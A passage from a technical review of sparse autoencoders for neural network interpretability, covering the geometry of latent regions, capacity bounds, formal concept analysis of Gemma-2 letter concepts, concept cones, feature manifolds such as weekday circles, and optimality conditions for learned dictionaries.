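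A concept whose inputs form a ring is harder to capture. Suppose they fill the region between distances 2 and 3 from the origin, and the other inputs form a cluster within distance 1 of it. Any latent that is active on the whole ring is active at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Its pre-activation at the origin, halfway between them, is the average of two positive numbers, so it is active there too. This is true of every such latent, so adding more doesn't help. But four latents whose boundaries form a square can separate the inner cluster from the ring. If the sides are 1.2 from the origin, the corners are about 1.7 from it, which is short of the ring's inner edge at 2.

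The impossibility result applies only to latents that are all active together. Five latents can describe the ring if the condition is that at least one of them is active. They face outwards in directions 72 degrees apart, and each has its boundary 1.5 from the origin. Every point of the ring then activates at least one of them, and no point of the central cluster activates any. Feature splitting has the same form in the set notation of Zhang and colleagues, because the region of a broad latent is roughly the union of the narrower latents' regions. Whether an SAE can represent a ring therefore depends on which combinations of latents researchers allow when they interpret it.

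### The cost in latents

Approximation has a simple condition. A group of ReLU latents can approximate a concept to any accuracy if and only if the concept is convex, apart from parts that have no weight under ν. The harder question is how many latents it takes. Suppose the concept C lies in a flat r-dimensional part of activation space, where r is at least 2, and let K be a smooth, rounded convex shape in the same part. For large enough m, some group of at most m latents achieves

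error ≤ ν(C Δ K) + A · m^(−2/(r−1))

The first term is the weight of the places where C and K disagree, which more latents can't reduce unless K is a better match. The second is the cost of approximating a rounded shape with flat sides. A is a constant that depends on K, ν and r. (The rate also assumes that ν has a continuous, positive density.)

In the plane, the second term shrinks like 1/m². A square around a circle of radius 1 has an area about 0.86 larger than the circle's. The excess falls to 0.17 with eight sides and 0.04 with sixteen, so doubling the number of sides cuts it by a factor of four to five. The second term shrinks much more slowly in higher dimensions. Halving it takes twice as many latents when r is 3, four times as many when r is 5 and about 181 times as many when r is 16. For rounded concepts in spaces with hundreds of dimensions, the bound guarantees almost nothing.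 Flat-sided concepts can need far fewer latents, since 2r latents describe an r-dimensional box exactly.

The capacity bound counts how many concepts can have their own group of latents. If an SAE has d latents and each concept uses at most k of them, the number of concepts is at most the number of non-empty groups of that size:

number of concepts ≤ C(d, 1) + C(d, 2) + … + C(d, k)

Here C(d, r) is the number of ways to choose r latents from d. With 100 latents used singly or in pairs, there are 100 + 4,950 = 5,050 possible descriptions. Allowing groups of three as well raises this to 166,750. Describing a million concepts takes a million latents if each concept has its own, at least 1,414 if pairs are also allowed, and at least 182 if groups of three are allowed as well.

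These numbers are upper limits, because the bound counts labels regardless of whether the latents in a group are ever active together or whether their joint region means anything. Zhang and colleagues also give n(n − 1) as a sufficient number of latents for n concepts, or 90 for ten, if a single latent can separate any one concept from any other.

### How well trained SAEs do

The theorems assume that the latents can be chosen freely, but training fits them to reconstruct the data. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on labelled data and measured how well groups of latents matched the labels. For each concept, they usually ranked the latents by F1 and scored the joint region of the best one, then the best two, and so on.

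Their first synthetic dataset has eight separate clusters. For a cluster surrounded by others, a ReLU SAE with about nine active latents per input had an F1 score of 0.405 with one latent and 0.887 with seven. For a TopK SAE with seven active latents per input, the score rose from 0.441 with one latent to 0.958 with three. These are the best results from ten random seeds. Using the best results makes sense for testing whether a good combination can occur, but the scores varied substantially between seeds.

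A concept can need several latents even when its geometry is simple. One latent can reach a perfect score for a cluster at the edge of the data, but in the ReLU SAE with about nine active latents, the best single latent scored only 0.475, while three together scored 0.996. The dictionary lacked a well-placed boundary, and combining badly placed ones made up for it.

For real data, Zhang and colleagues used photographs from ten Imagenette classes, encoded by the vision model DINOv3, and embeddings of sentences from Yelp reviews. Five ReLU latents raised the F1 score for the tench class from 0.446 to 0.768. On Yelp, three latents raised the score for one-star reviews by less, from 0.541 to 0.590. The Yelp labels are noisy because each sentence gets the star rating of its whole review, so a neutral sentence in an angry review counts as one-star. A low score on Yelp may therefore be due to the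 labels as much as to the SAE.

Of the 15 concepts in the two datasets, 13 had their best ReLU score with several latents. But when Zhang and colleagues compared both types of SAE, a single TopK latent gave the best score for 12 of the 15. Such a latent looks simple to interpret, but its region also depends on the pre-activations of the other latents, so the convex-hull criteria don't apply to it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an SAE with k = 2 has three latents with pre-activations 1, x + 2 and 2 − x. At x = −2 they are 1, 0 and 4, so the first latent is active. At x = 0 they are 1, 2 and 2, so it is inactive. At x = 2 they are 1, 4 and 0, so it is active again. One TopK latent can therefore isolate two outer clusters from the cluster between them, which no number of jointly active ReLU latents can do.

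On the photographs, training was a bigger obstacle than geometry. Zhang and colleagues ran the direct test of linear separability that Hindupur and colleagues had left out, training linear classifiers on the class labels, and reached an F1 score of about 0.998 on the training data. The best combinations of latents they evaluated reached 0.897 for TopK and 0.752 for ReLU. The comparison isn't fair to the SAEs, which never see the labels during training. Still, it shows that nearly perfect half-spaces existed for these classes and that the SAEs didn't learn them. (The two studies used different versions of the vision model.)

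The sparsity setting also affects how many latents a concept seems to need. When few latents are active per input, each tends to cover a different part of a concept, so requiring several to be active at once misses many of the concept's inputs and lowers F1. When many are active, each covers a broad region, so it takes more of them to exclude inputs outside the concept. Wider ReLU SAEs tended to need fewer latents per concept at similar sparsity, though this varied a lot between concepts.

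An SAE can also pick out a concept that was absent from its training data. Zhang and colleagues removed the tench photographs, trained new SAEs, then looked for combinations of latents that matched the tench. With the photographs included, a single TopK latent scored 0.98; without them, the best combination scored 0.80. For ReLU SAEs, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.74. The 0.74 reflects a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.61, so the combination rarely included other classes but missed many tench. The tench is the easiest of the ten classes to separate linearly, so scores for other classes would probably be lower. Choosing the latents also required tench labels, so the result is evidence that the code retains the information, but not that someone without the labels would have noticed it.

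One test of approximation added artificial points in empty parts of activation space. When these made up 20 per cent of the data, only 2.2 per cent of them fell inside the selected regions on Imagenette, and 0.6 per cent on Yelp. But latents chosen to exclude more of these points made more mistakes on real photographs. Most of the artificial points lay in random directions, where they may be easier to exclude than realistic inputs close to a concept.

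### Two maps and a lattice

A researcher can start with a concept and look for latents, or start with latents and look for a concept. The two searches need not agree. Zhang and colleagues relate them with formal concept analysis, an established branch of mathematics that organises objects by their shared attributes. Here the objects are inputs and the attributes are the latents active on them. For instance, suppose an SAE has three latents and the data contain four words:

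| Input | Latent 1 (times) | Latent 2 (weekdays) | Latent 3 (starts with M) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | active | active | active |
| Tuesday | active | active | – |
| March | active | – | active |
| Madrid | – | – | active |

One map, f, takes a set of inputs and returns the latents that are active on all of them. The other, g, takes a set of latents and returns the inputs on which all of them are active. For Tuesday and March, f returns latent 1, the only latent active on both. Applying g to latent 1 returns Monday, Tuesday and March. Monday is added because every latent active on both Tuesday and March is also active on Monday.

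A set of inputs is closed if applying f and then g returns exactly the same set. Monday and March form a closed set because f gives latents 1 and 3, and g returns the same two words. No single latent picks out this pair, but latents 1 and 3 together do. Madrid alone isn't closed, because the only latent active on it is also active on Monday and March.

A closed set of inputs together with its latents is called a formal concept, and this table has six:

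| Inputs | Latents active on all of them |
| --- | --- |
| All four | None |
| Monday, Tuesday, March | 1 |
| Monday, March, Madrid | 3 |
| Monday, Tuesday | 1 and 2 |
| Monday, March | 1 and 3 |
| Monday | 1, 2 and 3 |

Ordered by inclusion of their input sets, these six formal concepts form a lattice, which means that any two have a largest common part, called the meet, and a smallest common container, called the join. The meet contains the inputs that both concepts share. The join contains every input on which all their shared latents are active. For example, the join of the fourth and fifth rows keeps latent 1 and contains only Monday, Tuesday and March. Larger sets of inputs have fewer latents in common, so f and g reverse the order.

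The lattice can include sets that humans have no word for. A closed set may look uninterpretable because it isn't on the list of human concepts, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that such sets are natural candidates for the new words that Hewitt and colleagues propose. But a closed set could equally be an accident of where the SAE's boundaries fall, so closure alone isn't evidence of a machine concept.

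Results on a second synthetic dataset support this caution. The dataset has 12 overlapping clusters whose labels contain no hierarchy, yet the SAEs produced an apparent one. The joint region for an inner cluster contained 92 to 95 per cent of its outer neighbour, whereas the region for an outer cluster contained only 70 to 73 per cent of its inner neighbour. Zhang and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the geometry of the learned boundaries.

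It also caused misinterpretation. Here, a parent is a cluster whose joint region contains another whole cluster. In at least 80 per cent of cases, the latents chosen as the best match for a parent matched a different cluster better. For clusters at the bottom of the apparent hierarchy, this happened less than 5 per cent of the time.

### Letters in a language model

Zhang and colleagues then used the lattice to study 36 existing SAEs, 18 ReLU and 18 TopK, trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. The inputs were 168,964 tokens made up of English letters, and the 26 human concepts were the sets of tokens starting with each letter. The model's activations contained the first-letter information, since a linear classifier could read the letter from them with an accuracy of 0.958.

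Exact formal concept analysis failed on these data. Latents that are active on most of a letter's tokens each miss different ones, so the region where they are all active often leaves out many of the letter's tokens. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a looser version, in which each letter is assigned a node, the smallest activation region that contains at least 70 per cent of the letter's tokens. The node matches the letter if at least 70 per cent of the node's tokens start with that letter.

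Only 5 per cent of the 936 combinations of SAE and letter matched. Most often, in 55 per cent of combinations, the node contained nearly all of one letter's tokens and no other whole letter, but was 2.7 times as large as the letter's set of tokens. The extra tokens often had the letter in second place or at the start of a later word. The node for B, for example, also contained "getBean" and "listBox". Choosing the latent with the best F1 score for each letter, instead of the smallest one that covers it, also gave a match in 5 per cent of combinations. The SAEs seem to have learned something like "the letter near the start", which is close to the human concept but broader.

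An ordinary test of explanations could miss this. A short rule that a language model wrote for the B node scored 0.93 on a selected sample of held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The rule was too broad, and the sample contained too few of the tokens it wrongly included.

Hierarchies fared worse. Every token that starts with "st" also starts with S, so the node for "st" should lie inside the node for S. Zhang and colleagues checked 1,614 nested pairs in each SAE, mostly prefixes, along with some word lists such as weekdays within words about time. That gave 58,104 comparisons:

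| Result | Share of comparisons |
| --- | --- |
| The narrower node lies inside the broader one | 0.8% |
| Both concepts have the same node | 39.4% |
| Neither node contains the other | 29.3% |
| The broader concept has no usable node | 30.1% |
| The nesting is reversed | 0.4% |

The 0.8 per cent figure overstates the failure. When two concepts have the same node, the SAE has lost the distinction between them but hasn't contradicted the hierarchy. About two-thirds of the comparisons also involve a three-letter prefix inside a two-letter one, such as "str" inside "st". A language model may have little use for a separate concept for words starting with "str", so a missing node for it is weak evidence of how SAEs treat hierarchies that matter to the model.

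The pairs in which neither node contains the other are more informative. Two-letter prefixes gave this result 27 per cent of the time, but only 1.4 per cent of the time when Zhang and colleagues replaced the prefix with a random set of the same size from the same letter. The difference arises because of what the nodes represent. Tokens that start with "tw" have a W near the start, and the node for W was smaller than the node for T, so "tw" ended up under W. Word lists showed a similar pattern, keeping their nesting in 12 per cent of comparisons. In 60 per cent, neither node contained the other, compared with 13 per cent for random sets. The word-list figures come from only 11 pairs of lists, tested in all 36 SAEs.

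The results look better for the SAEs when the search starts from latents. Zhang and colleagues took the region of one latent and found the smallest other region that contained at least 70 per cent of it. When the larger region covered less than 1 per cent of tokens, it matched a broader category that included the smaller one in 70 per cent of the 40 pairs they tested. For instance, latents for Reuters and CNN lay under one for news media. But of the latents that lay under another, 87 per cent lay under a much wider one. When the wider latent was active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, only 3 per cent of the pairs made sense as categories.

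They also examined 120 pairs of latents that were active together far more often than chance. A short rule described the shared tokens well in 31 per cent of the pairs. In one of these pairs, a latent for forms of the word "add" and another for verbs of sorting and arranging were both active on verbs that mean "add", "insert" or "delete". Other pairs shared tokens with no describable pattern, even when the latents were active together 18 times as often as chance.

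The contrast between the two directions comes partly from the experiment's design. A language model can write a description for almost any set of tokens, whereas a human concept has to match one of the latents the SAE already has. The human concepts were mostly about spelling, and each token appeared in a short list of examples rather than in ordinary text, so concepts that depend on the meaning of a sentence could not appear. Zhang and colleagues set the 70 per cent thresholds by hand. They added the analysis of second letters after seeing the first results, so "the letter near the start" is an explanation they fitted to these SAEs and haven't yet tested on others.

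## What sums of atoms can span: cones, hulls and curved concepts

The encoder determines when a latent is active, but what the active latents can add up to depends on the geometry of the decoder's atoms. For example, a concept that forms a curve may need several atoms even if the encoder detects it perfectly.

### Directions and points

In most SAEs, a latent's value can be any non-negative number. If we ignore the decoder bias, the reconstructions lie in a cone, the set of all sums of the atoms with non-negative weights. Each atom acts as a direction, and its latent's value is the distance along it. If the values must also sum to 1, as they do in SpaDE, the atoms act as points, and every reconstruction is a weighted average of them that lies in their convex hull.

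For example, the cone of the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) is the quarter of the plane with no negative coordinates, while their hull is only the triangle with those three corners. The average of the first and third atoms, (0.8, 0.4), lies in both. Twice that vector, (1.6, 0.8), lies in the cone but outside the triangle.

Points work badly as atoms when concepts add together. Suppose an activation vector is the sum of a vector for a day of the week and a vector for a month. If atoms are directions, 19 are enough, seven for the days and twelve for the months. If atoms are points, covering every combination takes 7 × 12 = 84, and none of them represents a day on its own. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla and colleagues prove a general version of this. When two concepts lie in orthogonal subspaces and the points closely cover their sums, every point is far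 from either concept alone, unless the other concept's contribution can be small.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) proposes combining the two views for vision models. Each attention head, a component that mixes information between image patches, outputs a weighted average of vectors, and the outputs of different heads add together. Activations might therefore be sums of points, one from each of several hulls. An SAE that matched this structure would need a separate sum-to-one constraint for each group of latents.

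### Comparing cones with human labels

Supervised methods learn directions too. A concept bottleneck model uses an activation vector to predict human-labelled concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the class from those concepts. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, point out that the concept scores lie between 0 and 1, so they are non-negative, like an SAE's code, and the model's concept directions also generate a cone. On this view, the two methods differ only in how they choose the cone.

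The similarity is a bit loose, because an SAE adds its atoms together to reconstruct the activation vector, whereas a bottleneck model uses its directions only to compute scores, as an SAE does with its encoder rows. In superposition, the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction the concept adds to the activation, as Bricken and colleagues found when they untied the encoder from the decoder.

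To test whether an SAE's cone contains a labelled direction v, Rocchi and colleagues look for non-negative weights α that minimise

‖v − (α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + …)‖² + λ‖α‖₁

where the w's are the SAE's atoms. Coverage is the total squared length of the resulting sums, divided by the total squared length of the labelled directions. For example, suppose the atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and ignore the penalty. The direction (0.6, 0.8) has a coverage of 1, although the nearest atom is 37 degrees away. For (0.6, −0.8), the nearest point in the cone is (0.6, 0), so the coverage is 0.36.

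They also measure how much of the variation in the bottleneck model's scores a linear map can predict from the SAE's code (R²). These are some of the results for the vision model DINOv2 on CUB, a collection of bird photographs:

| SAE | Coverage | R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK, untrained | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| TopK | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| JumpReLU | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| ReLU | 0.75 | 0.94 |

An untrained SAE with random atoms has about the same coverage as the best trained ones, because random directions generate a very large cone. By Wendel's theorem, the cone has an even chance of filling the whole space when there are twice as many random directions as dimensions, and in high dimensions it almost certainly does when there are three times as many. Rocchi and colleagues conclude that high coverage means little without the other measures.

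R² separates trained from untrained SAEs more clearly on ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, where it is 0.77 for the trained TopK SAE and 0.27 for the untrained one. But R² depends on the whole code, so it can be high even if no single latent matches a labelled concept. When the researchers compared the most active latents with the most active labelled concepts on each image, F1 stayed below 0.18 in all their main results. There is decent evidence that trained SAEs preserve information about human concepts, but much less evidence that individual atoms correspond to those concepts.

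Allowing more active latents, or more latents in total, raised coverage and R² but made the atoms less similar to the labelled directions. Rocchi and colleagues recommend intermediate sparsity and about twice as many latents as dimensions. Someone who cares more about individual atoms might reasonably choose different settings.

### Tying the atoms to the data

Many different cones reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so training can end at a different dictionary each time. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this by requiring every atom to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, which puts the atoms in the convex hull of the data. The latents' values don't have to sum to 1, so the reconstructions lie in the cone of the data rather than its hull.

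With hundreds of millions of activation vectors, learning these averages directly is impractical. The researchers instead average 32,000 cluster centres, and in a relaxed version they add a small learned correction to each atom:

atom = weighted average of cluster centres + correction of limited length

Stability here is the average cosine similarity between the atoms of two dictionaries trained on the same data with different random seeds, after pairing the atoms as well as possible. On DINOv2, stability was 0.54 for TopK, 0.71 for ReLU and 0.93 for the relaxed archetypal SAE. The relaxed archetypal SAE explained 89.3 per cent of the variance, almost as much as TopK's 89.5 per cent.

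The hull constraint may not be what makes the dictionaries stable. Fel and colleagues standardise the data first. If this includes subtracting the mean, as it usually does, the origin lies inside the hull, and so does a short enough vector in any direction in which the data vary. The latents' values can grow to compensate for short atoms, so the constraint rules out no useful direction. In the published pseudocode, every atom starts at a cluster centre. If different runs share their cluster centres, they begin with the same dictionary, which may account for some of the stability. Starting an ordinary TopK SAE from the same centres would be a useful comparison.

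A stable dictionary can be consistently wrong, so tests against known concepts matter more. In one test, each image was a collage of four objects from a set of 9 to 20, and for each object the researchers looked for the latent that best predicted whether it was present. The relaxed archetypal SAE was 94 per cent accurate on DINOv2, compared with 81 per cent for TopK. The improvement is larger than it looks, because always guessing that an object is absent would score between 56 and 80 per cent, depending on the size of the set.

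### Two ways to reconstruct a circle

All of these methods assign a concept one direction or one point, but some concepts seem to form curves or surfaces, called manifolds. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found that days of the week and months of the year form circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for calendar arithmetic, like finding the day two days after Monday.

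Suppose a concept's activation vectors lie on the unit circle, so each is (cos θ, sin θ) for some angle θ. Four atoms along the axes, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), can reconstruct every point exactly. The L1 cost is |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is 1 on an axis and 1.41 halfway between two axes. Twelve evenly spaced atoms offer other options:

| Dictionary | Atoms used for each point | Largest error | Largest L1 |
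| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four atoms along the axes | At most two | 0 | 1.41 |
| Twelve atoms, 30 degrees apart | The nearest one, with weight 1 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Twelve atoms, 30 degrees apart | The two nearest | 0 | 1.04 |

The four atoms work like a coordinate system and are easy to interpret as a group, since the same four describe the whole circle. The twelve atoms tile the circle, each covering an arc. Two neighbours at a time reconstruct it as accurately as the four atoms do, with no more active latents and a smaller L1 norm. Dorrell's form of the loss adds 2λ times the L1 norm to the squared error. With λ = 0.1, the average loss for the best codes is 0.235 with the four atoms and 0.194 with the twelve. An L1 penalty therefore favours tiling, although the group of four is easier to understand.

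### Curves that use up latents

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as the SAEs divided the circle among dozens of latents. They worry that a large SAE might use its extra latents to tile common manifolds instead of finding rarer concepts.

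Their model treats training as a decision about how many latents to give each concept. It assumes that each latent serves only one concept and that different concepts lie in orthogonal subspaces. The frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a concept with n latents is proportional to n^−β. For an SAE with N latents, the best allocation gives

concepts found ∝ N, if β > α

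concepts found ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α)), if β < α

If α is 0.5 and β is 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so an SAE with ten times as many latents learns only about five times as many concepts. In a simulation where only the most common concept was a manifold and β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents learned 3 million concepts.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs have this problem. To estimate α, they sorted the latents of some public SAEs for Gemma 2 by how often they activate. They measured slopes between −0.57 and −0.74, which they interpret as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent stands for one concept. But the slope in their formula is −(1+α), so these measurements would make α negative, in which case extra latents would keep capturing new concepts.

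If a concept varies in strength, its activation vectors fill a thick ring instead of a thin circle. Michaud and colleagues also found that, on data like this, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, which corresponds to the four-atom solution. They consider such data more realistic and think this result is probably the best argument against the problem.

The encoder probably explains why tiling stops. The L1 penalty would still be lower with the twelve atoms, because it grows in proportion to strength for every code. But a ReLU latent is active on a half-space, so the range of angles it covers widens with radius. If its boundary is 0.45 from the origin, it covers an arc of 52 degrees at a radius of 0.5 and 154 degrees at a radius of 2. TopK latents respond mainly to angle, so a TopK SAE might still tile a thick ring, but the experiments covered only ReLU and JumpReLU.

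If a real SAE tiled a manifold finely, many of its atoms would be nearly parallel. Michaud and colleagues found few such atoms in the Gemma SAEs. They found more in an SAE for the vision model InceptionV1, though some of these may be duplicates.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues say that a small, fixed group of atoms captures a manifold if it can reconstruct the manifold's whole contribution to the activation vector. The group should have about as many atoms as the manifold's subspace has dimensions, which is two for a circle. An ordinary SAE needs slightly more. With non-negative weights and no contribution from the decoder bias, two atoms can reach only the wedge between them, so a full circle takes at least three.

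They also prove that an SAE with a small reconstruction error captures a k-dimensional manifold if k of its atoms span the right subspace and every pair of atoms in the dictionary has a similarity below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle (k = 2), the limit is 1/3. The theorem assumes an idealised encoder, and the similarity condition excludes tiled dictionaries, such as the one with twelve atoms, where neighbours have a similarity of 0.87.

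The alternative to capture is tiling, which has two forms. In shattering, each atom covers its own part of the manifold and overlaps little with the others. In dilution, several atoms are active at each point, and the set of active atoms changes gradually along the manifold. In an example from Goodfire's summary, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, one latent responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat. Both labels are accurate, but neither shows that the model represents temperature on a continuous scale.

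In a controlled test, Bhalla and colleagues built 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, and added a few of them together to make each data point. TopK SAEs with 512 latents captured the manifolds best at intermediate values of k. In a statistical model fitted to the latents' joint activity, the latents separated most cleanly into one group per manifold when k was about 8 to 16. Each data point in the evaluation set combined four manifolds, which averaged between two and three dimensions each, so these values of k roughly match the number of dimensions in use. With a lower k, too few latents are active to span the manifolds present, while a higher k also activates redundant ones.

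They then trained five types of SAE on the 19th layer of Llama 3.1 8B and examined manifolds such as colours, ages, years and days of the week. None of the SAEs achieved compact capture. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of a manifold even when there were already many more latents than the manifold has dimensions, which is a sign of dilution.

Individual latents can be meaningful even in this regime. On the manifold for calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit and others that responded to the decade. Bhalla and colleagues count these as partial views of one helix. But a latent for "ends in 7" may also be a good concept, and we can't tell from the helix's shape whether the network uses the digit, the position on the curve or both.

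Researchers can sometimes recover the groups after training. Similarity between atoms is a poor guide, because atoms that span a plane can be at right angles. Bhalla and colleagues instead look for latents whose activity remains related after accounting for the activity of all the others. Latents that capture a manifold together tend to be active together, while latents that shatter it are rarely active at the same time. Dilution mixes both patterns and makes the groups harder to find. The method recovered manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and suggested a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Goodfire still doubts that grouping latents after training is the most efficient approach.

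### Do the points between the days mean anything?

The points for the seven days of the week can lie on a circle without the network using the arcs between them. If it doesn't use the arcs, one atom per day might be the right description and not a case of shattering. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether three language models use the arcs by fitting a smooth curve through the average activation vectors for the seven days.

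In Llama 3.1 8B, they moved the activation vector along this curve at an early layer. The model's output barely changed near each day but changed rapidly between days. At a late layer, the change was smoother. Bhalla and colleagues found smooth changes at the 19th of the model's 32 layers, so the choice of layer may explain some of the disagreement.

The arcs didn't represent the time of day either. Stating a clock time in the prompt moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing the vector towards the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted. In ordinary web text, the vectors formed seven clusters with little in between.

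This result makes the weekday circle a poor example of a continuous concept, but it doesn't refute the circular arrangement or its use in calendar arithmetic. It comes from one recent preprint about one concept, and the same tests could give a different answer for colour or temperature.

### Groups of atoms as the unit

A single latent captures only part of a continuous concept. Block-sparse featurizers build groups of latents into the SAE. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) divides the latents into blocks, only a few of which can be active at once. Latents in an active block can take any value, including negative ones. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) gives the example of a whole colour circle that activates as one unit.

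Grouping atoms into blocks removes the incentive to tile. One version penalises the length of a block's code instead of the sum of its absolute values. For a block with two perpendicular atoms, the code for a point on the unit circle is (cos θ, sin θ), whose length is 1 at every angle. More atoms couldn't reconstruct the circle with a lower penalty.

On synthetic sums of manifolds, the best-matching blocks explained 93 to 97 per cent of the variance in each manifold's contribution, compared with about 53 per cent for a TopK SAE. A large advantage is expected here because the data follow the same assumptions as the method. The results on DINOv3 are more informative. The blocks described its activations more compactly than SAEs did, counting the information needed to store the codes, and the concepts typically had two to four dimensions. In InceptionV1, neurons that researchers had known as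 separate curve detectors turned out to read from one continuous manifold of curves.

Blocks also have drawbacks. Someone has to choose their size, and reconstruction alone favours large blocks, so Fel and colleagues use description length to choose it. The individual atoms in a block also have no meaning of their own, because rotating both atoms of a two-dimensional block and adjusting the code leaves the reconstruction and the penalty unchanged. A researcher has to work out what each position in the block represents, which takes more effort than labelling a latent.

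Training may not put a whole concept in one block, either. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) argues that giving a group enough capacity doesn't ensure that it captures a whole concept, and uses labelled image regions to guide the groups. This requires human labels, which unsupervised methods were meant to avoid.

Interpreting atoms as a group makes sense when inputs fill the space between them and the model responds to movement through that space. When inputs form separate clusters, as the weekdays seem to, a block can still describe their arrangement, but one latent per cluster is simpler and loses little.

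## The conditions every optimal dictionary must meet

The encoder limits which inputs a latent can pick out, and the atoms limit what the decoder can reconstruct. Within those limits, the loss determines which dictionary training moves towards. Most theorems about this assume something about how the data was generated, for example that each input is a sum of a few independent concepts, and prove that dictionary learning recovers those concepts. Nobody knows whether a language model's activations fit such an assumption, so Dorrell takes the data as given and works out the conditions that must hold at any local optimum, a solution that no small permitted change improves. If a dictionary breaks one of these conditions, some small permitted change would lower the loss, so training that works properly won't settle there.

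Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, took this approach first, for a slightly different problem. Their atoms must reproduce every signal exactly, the coefficients may be negative, and the best dictionary has the smallest total L1 norm of the coefficients. For two atoms at an angle θ, if the signs of their coefficients are unrelated, |cos θ| can't exceed the share of the second coefficient's total activity that falls on signals where the first coefficient is zero. If the coefficients are independent and each is non-zero on 10 per cent of signals, that share is 90 per cent, so the atoms can be anywhere from 26 to 154 degrees apart. If each is non-zero on 60 per cent of signals, the share is 40 per cent and the range shrinks to between 66 and 114 degrees.

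With more atoms, the condition requires a certain vector to lie inside a many-sided shape built from the signals that don't use a given atom. Sparse data make the condition easier to meet. In one example with three orthogonal atoms, 20 random signals were enough to meet it when half of the coefficients were non-zero, but 100 were not enough when 90 per cent were non-zero.

Gribonval and Schnass proved that any locally optimal dictionary must meet their condition. They also proved that a strict version of the condition guarantees a local optimum, but only when there are exactly as many atoms as dimensions. *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) extended the analysis to larger dictionaries. SAEs differ from both settings because their codes are non-negative and they accept some reconstruction error in exchange for sparsity. Dorrell adapts the necessary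 condition to this case.

### Removing the decoder

The derivation is easier once the atoms are out of the way. For each latent, write A for the length of its atom and B for the sum of its values over all N inputs. Dorrell starts with a loss that penalises the squares of both:

average squared error + (λ/N) × sum over latents of (A² + B²)

Multiplying an atom by σ and dividing its latent's values by σ leaves the reconstruction unchanged. At an optimum, σ must therefore make σ²A² + B²/σ² as small as possible. The minimum is 2AB, which occurs when the atom's length equals the latent's total activity. For example, an atom of length 1 and a total activity of 4 have a penalty of 1 + 16 = 17. Doubling the atom and halving the values gives 4 + 4 = 8, which is 2 × 1 × 4. Replacing A² + B² with its minimum gives

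average squared error + (2λ/N) × sum over latents of AB

Templeton and colleagues used this loss. It depends only on the product AB, so we can set every A to 1 without losing any solutions, which restores the usual loss with unit-length atoms. All three versions have the same optima, up to the scale of each latent. Dorrell takes this argument from *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations* (Bach, Mairal and Ponce, 2008).

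The version with squares puts no constraint on the atoms. For any given codes, finding the best decoder is therefore ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on squared weights), which has an exact solution. Let X̄ and Z̄ be matrices whose columns are the activation vectors and the codes, with the averages over inputs subtracted. The best decoder is

W = X̄Z̄ᵀ(λI + Z̄Z̄ᵀ)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Substituting this into the loss leaves a problem in the codes alone:

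minimise Tr[(λI + Z̄ᵀZ̄)⁻¹X̄ᵀX̄] + sum over latents of B², with every entry of Z at least 0

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is small when a linear decoder can recover the activations from the codes using short atoms, and the second term penalises activity. The codes now determine the atoms, so a condition on the codes can also restrict the angles between atoms.

This version depends on the codes only through the dot products between different inputs' codes. Dorrell shows that the loss is a convex function of those dot products, and that the whole problem is convex if there are at least N(N+1)/2 latents for N inputs. Every local optimum is then a global one. But a million inputs would require about 500 billion latents, and deciding whether a table of dot products could come from non-negative codes is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. Bach and colleagues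 proposed convex versions of dictionary learning and reported both positive and negative results with them. In practice, dictionary learning can end at many different local optima, so it makes sense to look for properties they all share.

### What the penalty leaves in the residual

One such property concerns a single latent. Raising its value by a small amount δ on one input reduces the squared error by about 2δ times the dot product of its atom w with the residual, and adds 2λδ to the penalty. At an optimum, no such change can help, so

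- w · residual = λ on every input where the latent is active, because its value could move either way;
- w · residual ≤ λ on every input where it is off, because its value could only go up.

In the example with the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), λ was 0.1 and the best code for the input (2, 1) was (1.1875, 0, 1.1875). That code leaves a residual of (0.1, 0.05), whose dot products with the three atoms are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1. The dot product equals λ for the first and third latents, which are active, and is less than λ for the second, which is inactive.

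We can also rearrange this property into a formula for the best value of each latent:

z = ReLU(w · (x − b) − overlap with the other active latents − λ)

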